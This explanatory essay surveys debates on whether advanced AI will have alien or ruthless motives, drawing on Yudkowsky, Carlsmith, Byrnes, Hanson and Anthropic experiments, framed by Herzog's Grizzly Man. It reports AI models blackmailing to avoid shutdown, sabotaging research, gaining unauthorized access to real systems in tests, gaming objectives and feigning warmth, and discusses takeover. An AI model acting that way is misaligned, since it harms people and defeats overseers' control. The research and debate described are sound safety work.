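Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI rather than design its motives, so in their view it will end up with many strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. With so many drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended. The AI could then always satisfy that drive slightly better by using more matter and energy, and people would die because it had other uses for what they need to live.

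Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current methods are too crude to produce an AI with almost the right values. He expects an AI whose goals look partly right in training but whose favorite outcome is nothing like what its developers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love and fun but not music. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a list of missing ingredients, but it still has the problem of the million unfamiliar options.

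*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is Carlsmith's detailed criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough, the result will be roughly worthless. He also finds it plausible that current methods produce alien motives. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often assume that an AI's motives must be exactly right. Developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he expects this approach to tolerate more error.

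He compares this to image recognition. Programs recognize cats in somewhat inhuman ways, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but they still classify most new photographs correctly. Finding the most catlike image possible would require a much more exact concept of a cat. Similarly, an AI might avoid lying because of a concept slightly different from honesty, and the two concepts might still agree in every case that matters. The same distinction limits Grace's point about faces, because a program that imitates typical faces isn't searching for the highest-scoring face.

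Carlsmith also rejects the inference that an AI with one open-ended drive would try to take over. The AI might have stronger motives against doing so, or fear the consequences of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a vastly superior AI would have many ways to take over and little chance of failing. If its training ruled out lying, it could look for a way that didn't involve lying. Carlsmith takes that problem seriously, but is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in anything much smarter than humans.

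He shows that strange motives need not be fatal, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need to argue that an AI's errors will be catastrophic. His own optimism depends on future AIs following instructions about as reliably as current ones do.

### Does human data make an AI humane?

An AI that learns from human writing acquires concepts such as honesty early. Carlsmith considers this an important difference from evolution, which could not make people directly pursue spreading their genes because they had no such concept until recently. An AI can know a concept without caring about it, but developers can try to train it to care about a concept it already has.

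Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. He agrees that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect of a random object, such as a clod of dirt. But he argues that an AI that can found companies or invent new sciences isn't a random object, and that something has to explain how it finds actions that work.

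Byrnes sees only two explanations for an AI's abilities that work in practice. The AI might imitate skilled humans, and so also pick up their ordinary decency. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way. Or it might search for whatever actions lead to its target outcome, as systems trained by reinforcement learning do when they are rewarded for results. Such systems exploit every gap in their objective. "It's good if the human is happy" can lead to drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes believes that only this kind of search can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so he expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent that ruthlessness.

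This argument is stronger than the one from random arrangements of matter because it concerns the process that would make an AI powerful. Its weak point is that it treats imitation and ruthlessness as the only options. One commenter replied that a language model with added reinforcement learning might pursue results while keeping the human-like goals it started with. Humans also search for effective actions, but their social instincts restrain them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which language models spend thousands of years inventing science in a sealed box. Something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and he expects its influence to overwhelm whatever the models first learned from people. The commenter also leaned towards expecting ruthlessness, but as an accident of careless training.

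Another participant in the wider debate complained that people who share Byrnes's view treat ruthlessness as the natural state of a smart mind and human kindness as the anomaly, even though humans are the only known example of general intelligence. In humans, the skills that would make an AI dangerous, such as reading people and winning their trust, come with empathy. This is some evidence that the skills and empathy go together, but it comes from a single species that evolved to live in groups, so it can't show that they must.

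### Experiments on taught values

Anthropic's researchers have tested how far the values they teach a model carry over to new situations. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then put it in three invented scenarios where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

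| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking because those conversations are so unlike the test. Nobody threatens the AI, and it only has to give thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which counts somewhat against the fear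 that rewards will erase taught values.

Training directly on cases like the test worked less well in situations unlike the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 resembles the AI that scores perfectly on the 100 options that testers can check.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same alignment training can still adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine what a model will value, much as Yudkowsky would expect.

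The evidence from later in 2026 was mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during tests, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor security, but also on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Doing harm to complete a task shows indifference rather than malice. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

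These results count against the idea that training can never produce more than a surface habit. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that their fixes still helped in larger models, but the largest was only 4.7 times the size of the original. Researchers also can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it declines. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why a model behaved well.

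Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic about current models but very worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he imagines choosing between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each arrive at after long reflection. He thinks the choice is close but would probably pick Claude.

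## How an AI differs from the bear, and where Carlsmith leaves Herzog

Carlsmith doesn't expect a powerful AI to be much like a grizzly, and he isn't sure that Herzog was right about the grizzly either.

### People in costumes

People build AIs, unlike the bears of Katmai. When people compare advanced AI to an alien invasion, Carlsmith points out that "we get to build the aliens". Developers can therefore at least try to give an AI decent motives, but they also have less excuse for treating it roughly. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said that people feel entitled to do a great deal to stop an invader, but that the case is different when they are carelessly creating the danger themselves.

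Egli complained that Treadwell acted as if the bears were "people wearing bear costumes". Carlsmith expects the reverse with AIs, which will wear "human costumes". Developers train them to seem human, and an AI may have its own reasons to seem more human, more conscious or more attached to people than it is. He mentions a film, unnamed to avoid spoilers, in which an AI with a woman's body makes a man fall in love with her, then leaves him to die behind thick glass without even looking at him.

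The bears had no reason to mislead Treadwell, so if he was wrong about them, he misled himself. Carlsmith compares this to the case of a woman he knew, who loved a man so strongly that she took a while to notice he didn't love her back. With an AI, people could mislead themselves, and the AI could also mislead them. An AI that has only learned to seem warm is about as likely to act warmly as one that cares, so a warm manner is poor evidence of caring.

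The same problem affects what an AI says about its own experience. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told people that it wanted to be alive. Carlsmith agrees that nobody should interpret this as they would if a human had said it. But he is impatient with the reply that such a system is "just" software or statistics, because people who say so rarely know what they are ruling out.

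Herzog found no kinship, understanding or mercy in the bears' faces. Carlsmith thinks AIs will at least have understanding. He imagines some of them as funny and gracious, with perfect table manners when they need them, and thinks a superintelligent one would know people better than their parents or therapists do. Such an AI could still have no mercy, like the paperclipper, but people could negotiate with it, which Treadwell could not do with a hungry bear.

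### The octopus, the bear and the superintelligence

Foster could safely be gentle with the octopus in *My Octopus Teacher* because he was much stronger than she was. She eventually rode on his hand and sat on his chest while he stroked her, and her safety depended on his character.

Treadwell was weaker than the bear that killed him, but he belonged to a far more powerful species. Rangers shot a bear near his camp the next day, and the bears of Katmai live in a park that people created and could abolish. His misjudgement led to two deaths and put nobody else in danger. If humans misjudged a superintelligent AI, there might be nobody able to stop it. Carlsmith notes that the risk of "getting eaten" is much lower with octopuses and bears than with AI, especially on a large scale.

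Humans facing such an AI would be closer to the octopus than to Foster. Carlsmith illustrates gentleness from the weaker side with *Arrival*, a film in which scientists meet octopus-like aliens across a transparent barrier. One scientist holds up a whiteboard reading "human", and an alien answers by spraying an intricate pattern of ink. The scene shows the sort of meeting he hopes for, but it gives no reason to expect one because it is fiction.

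### What "optimizer" leaves out

Carlsmith's main objection to Herzog concerns the bears' "dead eyes". Herzog doesn't quite deny that bears have experiences, but he makes them seem blank and machine-like. People who worry about AI often do the same to the paperclipper. The dry word "optimizer" suggests grinding machinery and encourages readers to imagine that a factory is killing them.

Many people assume that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous, and using a word that doesn't suggest feeling helps to correct them. But it can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that an AI that kills people can't be conscious. Human murderers have inner lives, and enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes have to defend themselves against a creature while remembering that it can suffer, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should abolish prisons or fight the Nazis without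 violence.

In the interview with Patel, Carlsmith distinguished an unconscious paperclipper from a conscious one that loves paperclips and enjoys making them. The two might leave equally worthless futures, because the conscious one wants more paperclips rather than more enjoyment, but only the conscious one could be hurt by cruelty.

Nobody knows how likely the second kind is. Consciousness might be an accident of human evolution, in which case other minds could do the same things without it. Or it might come with abilities that most sophisticated minds need, such as having a concept of oneself. Carlsmith doesn't know which view is right. Pleasure and pain raise the same question, since a mind might be conscious without feeling either.

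Carlsmith considers bears strong candidates for having experiences that matter morally. So Treadwell was right to see them as fellow creatures, though he was wrong to count on being safe. In his narration, Herzog doesn't separate these two questions. He finds neither an inner life nor mercy in a bear's blank stare, but a bear could have an inner life without being merciful.

### The Gardener

In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith turns from what deep atheists fear to what that fear may lead them to want. Someone who trusts neither Nature nor other minds has little room for yin, and will want to steer the future themselves or leave that to someone who shares their values.

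Carlsmith's main example is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which Moloch stands for unchecked competition that rewards power over goodness. Alexander's solution is "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Alexander admits that central control risks producing a Stalin, but he ultimately chooses the Gardener because complete freedom leaves everyone stuck in destructive competition.

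Yudkowsky has argued that humanity can survive only if someone uses AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a deadly AI. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

On this picture, humans and the feared AI want much the same thing. Yudkowsky has talked of wanting to "eat the galaxies", by which he means filling them with conscious beings who look around in wonder. The paperclipper wants the galaxies too, so Yudkowsky can't object to that desire itself, only to what the AI would do with the matter.

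Carlsmith thinks this leaves out something obvious. In his Stanford lecture, he said that a paperclipper that kills everyone, steals and overthrows governments acts wrongly, whatever it goes on to build. So would a human who did these things to create a paradise. Carlsmith also gives the example of a neighbour with a dull hobby. Other people may not enter the neighbour's backyard and rearrange it to produce more happiness, though they may step in if the neighbour is torturing someone there. He groups such norms under "niceness", "liberalism" and "boundaries", and thinks they were developed for roughly the problem of living with others who want different things.

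He also doubts that every capable agent would want to control the universe. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy, or extend only to next week, has little to gain from conquest. Being willing to accept power if it required no sacrifice or wrongdoing is also very different from trying to become a dictator. He calls the claim that capable agents would converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, and he finds hope in that weakness, although he still finds the risk disturbingly high.

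Some people who most dislike central control make Treadwell's mistake. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, and a few speak of following the "thermodynamic will of the universe". This sounds to Carlsmith like the old faith in a harmonious Nature, with the added risk of romanticizing bears "that are about to eat you at scale".

But unease about control is an unreliable guide. Patel compared safety tests that tempt an AI to misbehave with the Hundred Flowers Campaign, in which Mao invited criticism and then punished the critics. Carlsmith agreed that such resemblances are disturbing. Patel then argued the other side, citing environmentalists who set back the fight against climate change by opposing nuclear power because it didn't feel green. Carlsmith accepted that gentleness towards AIs could also end in catastrophe. In the lecture he warned against deciding that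 deep atheism is false because somebody could use it to justify frightening things.

### Hanson's charge of "othering"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the fear is largely prejudice. He recorded conversations with many people about AI risk, then wrote in Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation for their disagreements was that some people "other" the AIs more, meaning they single them out for suspicion or domination because they seem different.

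In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson expects companies to design AIs that think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs have to fit into jobs shaped for humans. He grants that they may behave strangely in unusual situations or deceive people when they can get away with it, but humans may too, and his remedy is to test and monitor the AIs. He also thinks people stay peaceful mainly for reasons other than kindness. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, but the law deters them, and so does the fear of becoming the next target. He advises against enslaving AIs that could resent it. AIs are so easy to copy that their wages would fall to near subsistence, so leaving them free would cost their owners little.

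Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob differs from his neighbours by liking murder, they can reasonably keep their babies away from him. Yudkowsky and like-minded people don't object to minds made of silicon, and they generally care about the welfare of digital minds that can be happy. Carlsmith thinks Hanson's optimism needs more argument, because training an AI to fit into the economy may not give it values like ours, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

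The retirees illustrate the second point. Workers have parents and expect to grow old, so they have a stake in the rule that protects retirees. AIs will never become human. They might still respect human property for fear of weakening their own property rights, but they could also agree on a rule that protects only AIs.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of Hanson's case, which is that AIs needn't unite. Clever people don't band together against everyone else, because they have little in common besides being clever. This is a fair objection to stories in which all AIs act together. Another reader answered that the outcome could look the same to humans unless some of the AIs are reliably on our side.

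Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that human values drift too, and that they do so mostly for reasons unrelated to rational argument. Even without AI, our distant descendants might build a world we would find worthless. If so, anyone who wants the future to be good seems to have a reason to control those descendants as well, which makes Carlsmith uncomfortable.

Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values, and beings who loved suffering would be too. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they didn't. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have talked him out of it. If so, he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent its abolition. This answer works only if argument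 could have changed his mind, and Hanson doubts that argument has much to do with how values change.

### Green

In *On green*, Carlsmith describes an outlook, which he calls green, that contrasts with deep atheism. The name comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose five colours some people use to classify temperaments. Green stands for nature, tradition, humility and yin. One of his examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once stopped an earthquake but lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would send it away.

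Yudkowsky attacks this attitude in his short story "The Sword of the Good". Its Lord of Dark is about to cast a spell that will give him power over reality. He says that wizards talk about the balance of nature only when they don't want to bother helping anyone. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks green makes people too content with things as they are, and he isn't sure it can explain why curing cancer is acceptable if ending death is not. But he notices that the story's hero kills a wizard at the Lord's request without asking whether there is another way, then entrusts the world to one man, the Lord, because the Lord's intentions are good.

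Carlsmith wants to keep two things from green. One is the enjoyment of responding to what we don't control, as in friendship, conversation and surfing. People might miss this in a future where they could design everything, including their lovers. The other is a kind of respect that he struggles to define. Casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber seems wrong to him, though he doesn't assume the tree is conscious, and he concedes that the feeling may not survive reflection. If an alien emissary billions of years old arrived, he would be afraid of it, but he would also want to learn from it before breaking it down into abilities and values to judge.

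This kind of respect doesn't require closeness, since Haakanson's people showed it to bears by staying away from them. Carlsmith also uses Alexander's image of a garden in a gentler way. A gardener plants and weeds but also has to let things grow, so a real garden needs yin as well as yang.

None of this is a plan for handling superintelligence. One admirer of *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* wrote that an approach based on niceness and boundaries would be lovely, but no workable version exists. Carlsmith also says these norms aren't enough to ensure a good future.

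### Bear spray without dead eyes

In the closing essay, *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith largely shares the deep atheist's mistrust. He is somewhat less sure than others that there are no objective moral truths, and wants humanity to be able to notice if there are. His larger disagreement is about what follows from mistrust, because predicting how something will behave doesn't settle whether to love it. Someone might carry bear spray in case they meet a bear, he writes, but "does that mean you see its eyes as dead?" Parents don't let a five-year-old manage their money, yet they love him, and a mountain can be beautiful even if climbing it would kill you.

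Carlsmith imagines a range of attitudes to an indifferent universe, from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who shudders at it, to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who is full of wonder. People in the middle find it merely blank. Carlsmith puts himself near Sagan, and he thinks Herzog often belongs there too. In *Encounters at the End of the World*, Herzog's documentary about Antarctica, divers swim under the ice in a place they call the cathedral. Herzog says they were "like priests preparing for mass", so he can evidently revere nature without needing it to care about people.

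This doesn't commit Carlsmith to revering cancer. He says that people mostly direct their reverence at particular things, such as stars or music, and that the right response to a hell would be to destroy it. He likes how the writer G. K. Chesterton compares loving the world to being loyal to a family home, which people have less reason to leave when it is in worse condition. On this view, love can make a person angrier about suffering. Carlsmith also insists that people are part of Nature, so how good Nature turns out to be depends partly on what they do.

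Separating love from trust is sound in principle but may be hard to maintain. Treadwell warned other people about the bears, but his affection seems to have influenced how he judged the danger to himself.

Carlsmith saw a similar danger in his own writing, worrying that essays about gentleness and tolerance invite soft, pretty phrases. Once, when he was reminded of what an indifferent universe means, he lost his taste for something he had been writing about yin. He therefore also praises strength and control in the essay. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. He says he opened the series with the image of a grizzly eating Treadwell alive to remember "teeth, and blood, and the costs of the wrong yin".
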